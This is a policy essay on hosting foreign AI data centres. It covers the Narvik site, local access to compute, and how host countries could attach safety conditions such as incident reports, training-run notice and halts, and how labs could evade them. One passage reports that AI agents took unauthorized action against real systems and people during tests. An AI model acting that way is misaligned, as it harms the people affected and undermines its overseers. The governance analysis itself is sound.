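The companies behind the Narvik site promised local access before they had signed any tenants. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, from July 2025, describes a 230-megawatt site that would have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 and might later more than double in size. Nscale, a British cloud company, would build the site and own it equally with Aker, a Norwegian investment company. According to Nscale (2025), the two companies had committed about $1 billion, enough for the first 20 megawatts.

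OpenAI wrote that Aker and Nscale "will also work to provide priority access" for Norwegian start-ups and researchers. Nscale wrote, slightly more firmly, that the owners "will also offer" it. Neither announcement gave a number of chips, a price or a date for this access, or explained what priority would mean once the site was full. OpenAI hadn't committed itself either, and only welcomed the opportunity to be an early customer.

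In September 2025 Microsoft signed a binding five-year contract worth about $6.2 billion, as Aker (2025) told the Oslo stock exchange. In April 2026 it agreed to take more than 30,000 additional Nvidia Rubin chips, to be delivered in 2027, according to Nscale (2026). Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI held talks about the site but never reached an agreement with Nscale.

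OpenAI says it hasn't abandoned Norway, and told ITPro that it would get computing capacity there through Microsoft (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*). OpenAI's models may therefore still run in Narvik, but Microsoft would hold the contract. Aker has also given up its direct half of the site and become Nscale's largest shareholder, so a Norwegian company still has a say, though now through a business with sites in several countries.

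The chips will also be late. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the building contractor had contracts for three buildings totalling 100 megawatts and expected to finish them in 2027. Production is also due to start in 2027, according to Digi.no's *Ja til sjøvannskjøling av datasenter i Bjerkvik*. Norwegian start-ups and researchers have presumably had no computing time from the site so far.

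The most concrete local benefit is a ten-year agreement with UiT that took effect in January 2026. The site's owners committed 100 million kroner (roughly $10 million), and the university will set up an innovation center and a research center for AI. UiT says this is its largest agreement with a private company. The commitment is less than 0.2 percent of the value of Microsoft's first contract, and UiT doesn't mention any reserved chips in its description of the deal.

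Norway could have asked for more, because its state export credit agency, Eksfin, is helping to finance the site (The Next Web, 2026), and a lender can set conditions. Nscale hasn't disclosed the loan's detailed terms, so Eksfin may have asked for local access privately. If it didn't, the government missed a good opportunity, because a company is easier to bargain with before it gets a loan.

### Reserved computing time elsewhere

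In August 2026 another Norwegian site, Tydal Data Center, gave one million chip-hours to the technical university NTNU and the research institute Simula (Fossen, 2026, *Tydal gir en million GPU-timer til NTNU og Simula*). That is equivalent to about 114 chips running for a year. Tydal valued the gift at 100 million kroner and said more would follow.

Days earlier, Tydal had announced a 16-year contract worth 55 billion kroner with an unnamed "leading American AI laboratory", according to Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026). The gift is about 0.2 percent of the contract's value. Tydal's chairman is also a professor at SimulaMet, a research center connected to Simula, so personal ties may partly explain the gift. The gift doesn't show that Norway has a policy other operators must follow.

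Norway has a clearer claim to LUMI-AI, a European public supercomputer in Finland. It is paying €20.4 million towards the machine, and its share will provide more computing power than Olivia, Norway's most powerful supercomputer, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026).

India's government subsidizes start-ups and researchers who rent from a pool of more than 38,000 chips, which private companies supply under government contracts. The subsidy brings the average price down to about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. The program doesn't depend on concessions from foreign tenants.

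In October 2025, Nvidia announced that South Korea would get more than 260,000 of its chips, including up to 50,000 for a government program that serves Korean researchers and companies. The government had already budgeted for about 13,000. In Armenia, the Firebird project has reportedly reserved about a fifth of its capacity for local and regional users and intends the rest for American companies.

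| Cluster or program | What local users are to get | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Narvik | "Priority access", with no amount or price | Statement of intent |
| Tydal | 1 million chip-hours for two institutions | A gift of a stated size |
| LUMI-AI | A share for Norway | Norway is paying for it |
| India | Chips at about 65 rupees an hour | Public program, which a government could change |
| South Korea | Up to 50,000 chips | Public money for 13,000, a plan for the rest |
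| Armenia | About a fifth of capacity | Reported plan |

The firmest terms are those that a government pays for. A host can probably get a binding share of a private operator's computing capacity too, but the operator will want something in return. At $10 an hour per chip, the starting price for recent chips in the Phillips-Robins model, 5,000 chips rented out 70 percent of the time bring in about $307 million a year. An operator asked to give up those chips for free would probably seek lower taxes, cheaper power or another site.

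### What 5 percent of a large cluster would buy

If a host reserved 5 percent of a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips for local users, 5,000 chips would be available to them. Running continuously, those chips could provide 5,000 × 8,760 = 43.8 million chip-hours a year.

This is more than enough to train a mid-sized model. In 2025, Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Its main training run took about 6 million chip-hours on similar chips.

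A frontier training run is much larger. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023, and Sieker cites an estimate that the most advanced training runs have grown 4.4-fold a year. At that rate, a leading run at the end of 2026 would take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. An H100 working at 40 percent of its top speed does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run would need about 3.5 billion chip-hours.

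| Training run | Chip-hours | Time on 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters (2025) | 6 million | 7 weeks |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters (2024) | 31 million | 8 months |
| Estimated frontier run, late 2026 | 3.5 billion | 80 years |

Llama 3.1 was Meta's best model two years ago, so the reserve is substantial. It would be enough for narrow training and a good deal of research. But even the entire cluster would need about four years for the frontier run. With Nvidia's newer B200 chips, each with a little over twice the computing power of an H100, the reserved part would still need about 35 years.

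The details of the contract matter almost as much as the percentage of compute reserved for local users. A training run needs thousands of chips at the same time, so 5 percent of the hours, spread across nights and weekends, would be much less useful than 5,000 chips that local users always control. The contract should also say whether local users get new chips when the tenant does.

Priority access wouldn't help universities that can't afford the computing time. Tydal values it at about 100 kroner ($10) per GPU-hour, so the 6 million GPU-hours for a model like Apertus would cost around $60 million, which few universities could pay. At India's subsidised price they would cost less than $5 million, though the chips aren't identical.

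### How a host could gain skills

A data center needs local workers, and some of them will learn skills they can use elsewhere. In July 2026 Nscale set up a company to run the Narvik buildings with Nordkraft, a regional energy group that is owned mostly by local municipalities and holds 49 percent of the new company. The company is hiring mechanical, safety and personnel staff, and plans to use local firms for maintenance, catering and snow removal, according to Nscale (2026). This work provides useful experience in running critical infrastructure, but very little of it involves building AI models. Nscale doesn't say how many jobs there will be.

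The number of jobs promised can be much higher. Trinidad and Tobago, a country of 1.5 million people, has signed agreements with American companies that are supposed to bring more than 5,000 jobs. GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers* reports that critics immediately asked what the country would get in return for its electricity and water.

Giving researchers computing time probably does more for AI skills. Sweden's public computing systems supported 3,352 research projects in 2025, and at least 1,447 scientific papers acknowledged their help, according to NAISS (2026), which runs them. The papers cover all fields, and some of the work would have happened anyway, but they are good evidence that researchers use public machines when they can get time on them.

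NAISS wants to spend its next round of funding especially on a much larger user-support team. Sieker similarly argues that the European Union's planned gigafactories will need to offer training, ready-made software and continuing support as well as chips. If a host negotiates only for chip-hours, many of its companies may not know how to use them.

AI capability also seems to depend more on researchers than on data centres. Sieker cites a survey that found that 57 percent of the world's top AI researchers worked in the United States in 2022, compared with 16 percent in Britain, France and Germany combined. Chinese labs have made very capable models with far fewer advanced chips, partly because they have many good researchers.

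South Korea has had some success in building national AI capability, but this is little evidence about the effect of hosting foreign AI compute, because the government supports competing groups of Korean companies that build their own models. According to the country's science ministry, as cited by Brookings, Epoch AI's list of notable models includes eight Korean models from 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones. Four more Korean models joined the list in the first half of 2026.

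There is little evidence on whether hosting builds local AI skills. The largest foreign-run AI clusters are too new to judge, and there doesn't seem to be a good study comparing AI skills in places that got one with similar places that didn't. High AI use in a host country is not necessarily a result of hosting. UiT cites a Microsoft report that ranks Norway third in the share of people who use AI, but Norway reached that position before the Narvik data center opened.

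Microsoft already recruits from UiT. Graduates who join Microsoft may learn more than they could at a small local firm and later start their own companies, or they may spend their careers selling Microsoft's services. The number who leave to found or join Norwegian AI companies would be a better test of the site's value than the number Microsoft hires.

Tax revenue could be the most dependable benefit. A host that collected $300 million a year from a large site could spend it on public clusters, scholarships and researchers' salaries without needing anything else from the operator. India, however, is giving up much of this revenue through its twenty-year tax holiday for foreign operators.

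### How dependence could deepen

Sieker cites an estimate that companies based in the United States or China operate 95 percent of commercially available AI compute. If American staff run a cluster in Norway and Norwegians maintain its cooling system, Norway may get better at cooling but remain just as dependent for everything else.

Software can make the dependence harder to escape. A ministry that builds its services on one company's cloud will write programs for that company's tools, train staff to use them and store data in the company's formats. It would have to redo much of that work to leave. In GZERO Media's report, Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations says Washington hopes that adopting American AI infrastructure will similarly make it harder for countries to switch to Chinese alternatives.

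Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that less than 1 percent of cloud customers switch provider each year. Some of those who stay are no doubt satisfied, so the figure doesn't measure how many feel trapped. Dependence on a provider has little to do with hosting, since a British ministry can come to rely as heavily on servers in Ireland as on servers in Britain. Hosting deepens that dependence mainly if a government agrees to buy the operator's services as part of the deal, or stops looking for alternatives because the data centre is nearby.

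A government can limit its dependence on one company by keeping its data in formats that other companies' software can read. Brookings recommends this for middle powers in general. Portability is much cheaper to arrange before a ministry has built many services on that company's tools.

Electricity is harder to get back. Running at full power all year, the 230-megawatt Narvik site would use about 2 terawatt-hours, more than Nordkraft's own plants in the region produce. The area has surplus power and limited lines to send it elsewhere, so this may have little effect on other users at first. But Fenstad reports that Nscale has also applied for 1 gigawatt at Helgeland and 140 megawatts at a second site in Narvik. Together the three sites would use about 12 terawatt-hours a year, around 8 percent of Norway's electricity production. Tydal's contract lasts 16 years and may run for another eight,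 so a factory that wants the same power in 2035 may not be able to get it.

The host also comes to depend on the tenant's plans. *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) reports that Microsoft withdrew in October 2026 as the main customer of Nscale's first British data center because late power connections had delayed the center. A few weeks later, Microsoft gave up an option, reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars, to expand at Nscale's site in Texas. Microsoft hasn't withdrawn from Narvik, and its contract there is binding. But Nscale has a strong reason not to give Norwegian start-ups chips that Microsoft wants, because Microsoft is its biggest customer there.

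### A public cluster of the same size

Britain owns Isambard-AI, a machine at the University of Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, slightly more than the 5,000-chip reserve in the example. The machine cost the government about £225 million (roughly $300 million) and opened fully in July 2025.

| | 5,000 reserved chips in a foreign-run cluster | Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The operator runs the machines, and the contract sets local rights | A British university runs them, and public bodies decide who gets time |
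| Cost to the public | Little at first, but probably lower taxes or other concessions | About £225 million, plus power, staff and eventual replacement |
| Use | Whatever the contract allows, with more capacity nearby to rent | Research, including AI safety work and a language model for Welsh |
| If the foreign company leaves | Local users probably lose their chips | The machine keeps running |

Public ownership gives a country much firmer control, but it doesn't remove the need for American chips. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in the Noetra project, which plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips to develop models for robots. Brookings points out that the cluster will remain exposed to US jurisdiction. Isambard-AI has the same weakness when its chips need replacing.

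A public cluster as large as the whole Narvik plan could be hard to fill. The EU wants each gigafactory to have the equivalent of at least 100,000 H100s. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. Sieker doubts that Europe has enough demand for their intended use, because only leading AI labs regularly need so many chips at once and Europe has just one, the French company Mistral. Sieker thinks the sites should serve many smaller customers instead. A hosted cluster with Microsoft as its tenant doesn't have this problem, so hosting is the safer way to fill a very large site, although public ownership is better for guaranteeing research time on a small one.

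Norway could afford to build more public computing and to reserve part of the foreign-run clusters it hosts for its own researchers. Its public supercomputer, Olivia, had 448 AI chips in February 2026, according to Sigma2's *Olivia expands* (2026). Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* estimates that the American company CoreWeave already runs a cluster of about 51,000 H100-equivalents in southern Norway. Five percent of that cluster would be more than five times the size of Olivia. Norway's Research Council has recommended spending 3.4 billion kroner on public computing and AI over five years, HPE (2025) reports, which would pay for a machine about the size of Isambard-AI. For now, Norwegian researchers have a better guarantee of computing time in Finland than at any foreign-run cluster in Norway.

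## Can a host make AI safety a condition of building there?

A government that can ask a data center's owners for computing time can also ask them for safety measures. It might want notice before a lab trains a very large model on its territory, or a test before the lab serves that model to customers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the leading labs' home countries will have the first claim on setting the rules, but that countries providing the infrastructure will have a "substantial say" over safety evaluations, permitted uses and the values built into models. This is hard to reconcile with their own warning that a host doesn't automatically control the models a foreign company trains there.

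### Data center operators as a checkpoint

The idea of enforcing AI rules through data centers is older than the deals in Abu Dhabi and Narvik. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares companies that supply computing power with banks, which governments require to check customers' identities, keep records and stop illicit payments. It proposes that compute providers protect models from theft, record who uses their chips, verify what large customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules.

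Heim and colleagues' main example was a 2023 executive order that required American labs to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations to the government. The order didn't provide a way to verify those reports, and the researchers thought cloud companies could do it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

They wrote mostly about what the US government could do through American companies. A host would have to rely on its control of the site to use the same checkpoint.

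### What a host could ask for

Planning consent gives a host the most leverage to set safety conditions because it comes before construction, when the company has spent little and can still change the building. A grid connection agreement lets the host read the site's meters and cut off its electricity. An operating licence lasts as long as the site, and its terms can change as models improve. A tax agreement lets the host reward a lab for cooperating without threatening to shut anything down.

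The table gives a rough judgement of which tool suits each demand. National laws differ, so some hosts would need new legislation.

| Demand | Most suitable tool | What the host could check |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | Operating licence | Chips and hours in the operator's billing records |
| Safety tests before training or release | Operating licence or tax agreement | The lab's results, or the model itself if the lab gives testers access |
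| Security for model weights | Planning consent for the building, licence for the rest | Locks, guards and network equipment; software only with expert help |
| Incident reports | Operating licence | Very little without the lab's own records |
| Inspection | Planning consent and licence | The building, the number of chips and the operator's records |
| Right to halt a run | Grid agreement and licence | A drop in power use |

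A regulator that issues licences can use them to enforce even informal rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) gives the example of the UAE central bank's guidance on AI. The guidance isn't formally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. A data center regulator could do much the same, though a company about to spend $38 billion would want to know how far the rules could change later.

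Incident reports are probably the easiest demand to justify to voters. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents that took unauthorized action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs. A host would have good reason to want to know if this happened in its territory.

Schwab and colleagues think a reporting duty needs a named recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a penalty to work. In the 20 jurisdictions they studied, only three provisions had both a deadline and a penalty. They found no duty to report serious incidents in the UAE, which plans one of the world's largest hosted campuses. The UAE could fill that gap through a site agreement without waiting for a national AI law.

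The right to halt a training run is the hardest to use precisely. A host can stop everything by cutting the power, but it needs the operator's help to stop one run while hospitals and banks keep using the rest of the site. Heim and colleagues think operators can easily close a customer's account but can't yet identify and stop a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data.

### What the host could see

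A host can estimate how much training a site could do from its electricity meter and a rough idea of the chips inside. Stargate UAE's projected 253,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40 percent of their top speed, would do about 3.5 × 10²³ operations an hour. They could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, while a site with 5,000 H100s would need more than a year and a half. Meter readings can therefore rule out a very large run at a small site, but at a big one they only show that such a run was possible.

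Network traffic helps show whether a site is training a model or serving customers. A site that serves customers exchanges data with the outside world all day, whereas a pre-training run on a single site sends most of its traffic between the site's own chips. A busy site with little outside traffic is therefore probably training a model. The method works less well for reinforcement learning, because generating rollouts looks a lot like inference.

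European governments already collect some of this information. Heim and colleagues point out that EU rules require data centers of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy use and their incoming and outgoing traffic. The rules have an environmental purpose. Because the figures are totals for a whole year, they would not reveal a two-week training run.

The operator's records are much better. They show how many chips each customer had and for how long, and a customer can hardly falsify them because the operator uses them for billing. Multiplying chips by hours gives an upper limit on the size of any training run.

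Operators can also guess what kind of work the chips are doing from technical data such as how busy each one is. In one set of experiments that Heim and colleagues cite, software told ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. That may not be good enough for a regulator, because at a site with 1,000 jobs a month the software would mislabel about 50. A customer could also disguise its work by changing how it uses the chips, although this would probably waste computing time.

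None of these records show whether a model is dangerous. A host can tell from the bill that a lab has trained a very large model, but to find out whether that model would help someone build a weapon, the host needs to test it or trust someone who has.

Good security makes a safety condition harder to check, because the chip feature that hides model weights from a machine's owner also hides them from an inspector. Heim and colleagues hope that similar technology could one day let a lab prove that it ran a certain test without revealing anything else.

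The approach also works better when the operator and the lab are different companies. An independent operator has some reason to report a tenant that breaks the rules, since its own licence is at stake. Google, as both operator and lab, would be reporting on itself. For such cases, Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

### Which work the terms would reach

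Conditions that a host attaches to a data center cover only the work done there. If a host requires a safety test before a lab serves a new model from its data center, the lab can serve the same customers from another country until the test is finished. The host's citizens would still get the untested model, but each answer would take slightly longer to arrive.

Training is the more important target for safety conditions, but most hosts seem to be getting inference. A lab can also split its training across countries. Suppose a model takes 5 × 10²⁷ operations to train, and the lab does 1 percent of the work in a country that requires notice of runs above 10²⁶. Only 5 × 10²⁵ operations would happen there, so a rule that counted only local operations would miss the model, even though its total is 50 times the threshold. A better rule would count all the operations used to train the model, but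 the host would have to rely on the lab's own figures for the other 99 percent.

Heim and colleagues doubt that a customer could avoid a well-chosen limit by splitting a run among cloud companies, because that would take more than ten companies. Splitting a run among one company's sites in several countries is much easier. Each government would then see only part of the run unless the governments shared their records, although the company would see all of it.

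A halt wouldn't prevent much either, because the lab could resume from a saved copy elsewhere. The host would gain a delay, during which other governments might decide what to do.

### Has any host tried this?

Companies and governments rarely publish their site agreements, so it is hard to know whether any host has made AI safety a condition of building a frontier cluster. The public terms of the best-known projects mainly cover other matters. Stargate UAE has security requirements and customer checks, but these came largely from US worries about China. At Narvik, the owners promised priority access and money for research.

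The United States tried something similar on its own land. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), an order from President Biden's last week in office, required the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each that they could lease to companies for frontier AI data centers. Its aims included better security at AI labs and more evaluation of the risks of powerful models. The American Public Power Association reports that the order set contractual obligations for developers on those sites.

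President Trump revoked the order six months later, and in the same document offered financial support to data center projects, possibly including grants and tax incentives (Federal Register (2025)). That left little time to see whether developers would accept the leasing plan's safety terms in return for land.

### Rules that follow the model to market

The European Union regulates AI models mainly through its market. Its AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they train them. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. Korea sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and adds two further conditions, so a model between the two thresholds faces stricter duties only in the EU.

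The EU also has an unusually strong regulator. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven of the jurisdictions they studied have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. It can demand information, run its own evaluations, and restrict a model or have the developer withdraw it.

Site rules and market rules would catch different models:

| Situation | Site rule | Market rule |
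|---|---|---|
| A lab trains a model abroad and sells it in the country | Not covered, unless the model also runs there | Covered |
| A lab trains a model in the country and sells it only elsewhere | Covered | Not covered |
| A lab trains a model in the country and uses it only for its own research | Covered | Usually not covered |
| A lab moves its cluster abroad but keeps its customers | No longer covered | Still covered |

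The last row is a good reason for a large market such as the EU to prefer market rules. A lab that moved its cluster from France to Texas would still have the same duties in Europe. Site rules make more sense for a country such as the UAE, which has few domestic customers but plans to host a lot of compute.

The third row contains the best argument for site rules anywhere. Labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a market rule may apply too late to prevent an accident or theft during development.

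Market rules have their own weakness, because a lab can sell the same model everywhere and write extra safety documents only for Europe. Schwab and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some expect Europe's influence to stay within Europe because the extra paperwork is cheap. Others note that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much.

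Most middle powers have so far done neither. Only 22 percent of the provisions in the study are legally binding, and ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no binding provisions. Among the 20, only the EU and Korea base a duty on a property of the model, such as the computing power used to train it.

### How much can a host ask before the lab leaves?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues use a financial model to estimate that a site in the UAE was worth about 3.5 percent more than one in the United States before the war with Iran, or roughly $350 million for a 100-megawatt data center. This suggests that safety terms that cost the company less than this would still have left the UAE ahead. The other eight countries in the model were already behind the United States, and even a short war puts the UAE slightly behind too.

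By that measure, most hosts have no room for extra demands. But the model compares one site with another, and labs short of compute want more sites than the United States can quickly connect to its grid. They may accept a somewhat worse deal abroad to get chips running sooner.

Safety terms also cost a company much more if they delay the site. In the model, a three-month delay costs an American site about $178 million. Security inspections would therefore cost the company far less if the host began them during construction rather than when the chips arrived.

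A host could offer faster approval to companies that accept safety terms, such as incident reports and security checks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest faster reviews for projects that meet certain conditions, such as using clean energy, and think governments that can shorten their approvals will have a lot of room to bargain. If the fast track saved a year, worth about $550 million to a 100-megawatt site in the model, the company would probably agree to the safety terms.

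Some requests would take a lab almost no extra work. The EU already requires safety documents from developers of the largest models, and California has a transparency law for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A host could ask for copies of what the lab produces under these laws. It would learn less from them than from its own tests, but it would know what the lab had told other governments.

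A right to halt training is at the other extreme. A lab would worry that the host might use it in a trade dispute, and OpenAI's pause of Stargate UK shows that a lab can leave for much more ordinary reasons. A lab would be more likely to accept the right if the host limited it to a short list of emergencies and let an independent panel decide when to use it.

### Could several hosts hold a common standard?

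A common safety standard, like a common minimum tax, would be easier to maintain than a compute cartel. Labs might even prefer it to different tests in every country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that allies should recognize one another's safety tests, so a lab would need to pass only once.

Hosts would still be tempted to undercut one another. Heim and colleagues expect that some governments, particularly those that doubt the risks of AI, might offer looser rules to attract investment, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. They propose a club whose members get the best chips only if they enforce the rules. Similarly, countries follow international standards on money laundering partly because their access to American banks depends on it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies get large numbers of advanced chips only if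 they accept government oversight.

Both proposals depend on whoever controls the chips. A group of hosts without the United States could refuse permits to a lab, but it couldn't keep Nvidia's chips from a country that left the group. Even if every country other than the United States and China joined, the group would cover less than a fifth of the world's AI compute, and a lab could still build outside it, in Texas for example.

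Middle powers could start with an existing network. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a loose group, including Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, that shares information about AI risks. The network isn't designed for political action, but Chatham House thinks countries could build on it. Sharing operators' records through it would help governments work out the full size of a training run that a lab had split among several countries.

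*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* instead proposes a partnership whose members would rely as little as possible on foreign-owned compute, because renting it makes them more vulnerable over time. They would own a joint lab, so they could set its safety tests without having to bargain for them.

The *Blueprint* also suggests that strict standards could be good for business, since many valuable industries won't use AI widely until they trust it. That might help a jointly owned lab find customers. It would do less for a host with an American tenant, because customers can get the same model from a data centre in Texas.

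### Leicht's objection and a reply

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that safety advocates misjudge middle powers' interests. He thinks these countries cannot realistically control how American and Chinese labs develop AI. If a European rule became a real burden, a lab would ask the US administration to help it get around the rule. He also thinks governments short of money and influence will ignore advisers who want them to use both for the world's benefit.

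Leicht would rather see safety advocates help middle powers defend themselves against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, keep their economies healthy and invest in protective technology. He argues that advocates who first push for unpopular rules lose the credibility they need for this work.

His essay is mainly about laws and treaties, but much of it also applies to site agreements. A host's bargaining power is limited, so if it insists on safety tests, it may have to accept less computing time for its universities or a weaker promise of access to new models.

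Some safety terms serve the host's own interests. Strong protection for model weights makes it less likely that criminals will steal a model from a site in the host's territory, and incident reports could give the host's hospitals warning of an attack. A government can defend both requirements on domestic grounds alone.

Forethought, a research group, proposes that middle powers use their leverage to make sure a future superintelligence would refuse to help the United States or China take power away from them. This demand concerns how a model behaves and rests entirely on national interest. But a country would need far more leverage than one data center provides, as well as a reliable way to test models for hidden loyalties.

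Leicht leaves some room for this, since he thinks middle powers might influence AI development again if they first became strong enough to matter. According to Schwab and colleagues, most middle powers already regulate mainly how people use AI, which is what Leicht recommends.

### Could Washington override the terms?

Washington can reach many hosted sites through the American companies that run them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 48 percent of them by investment value, and 56 percent of those reported to involve AI. The true figures may be higher, since the researchers couldn't identify an operator for more than a third of the total value.

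US law can stop an American company from meeting a Norwegian planning condition, even though it can't cancel the condition. Under an order like the one against Anthropic in June 2026, a host's testers couldn't legally examine the model because they are foreign nationals, even if the site agreement gave them that right. Export rules could also hinder an inspection, because showing controlled technology to a foreign official may require US permission.

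The company would then have to break one country's rules. The host could bar it from running the site, but Washington could withhold chips from it and prosecute its managers at home. Most American companies would therefore probably obey Washington and try to renegotiate with the host.

Terms that match American policy are much safer. Washington already wants tight security for model weights and checks on customers, so it has little reason to object if a host asks for the same. It would be far more likely to step in if a foreign regulator delayed an American lab's training run. A host could avoid some of these conflicts by accepting US safety tests in place of its own, but it would then rely on Washington's judgement of which models are safe.
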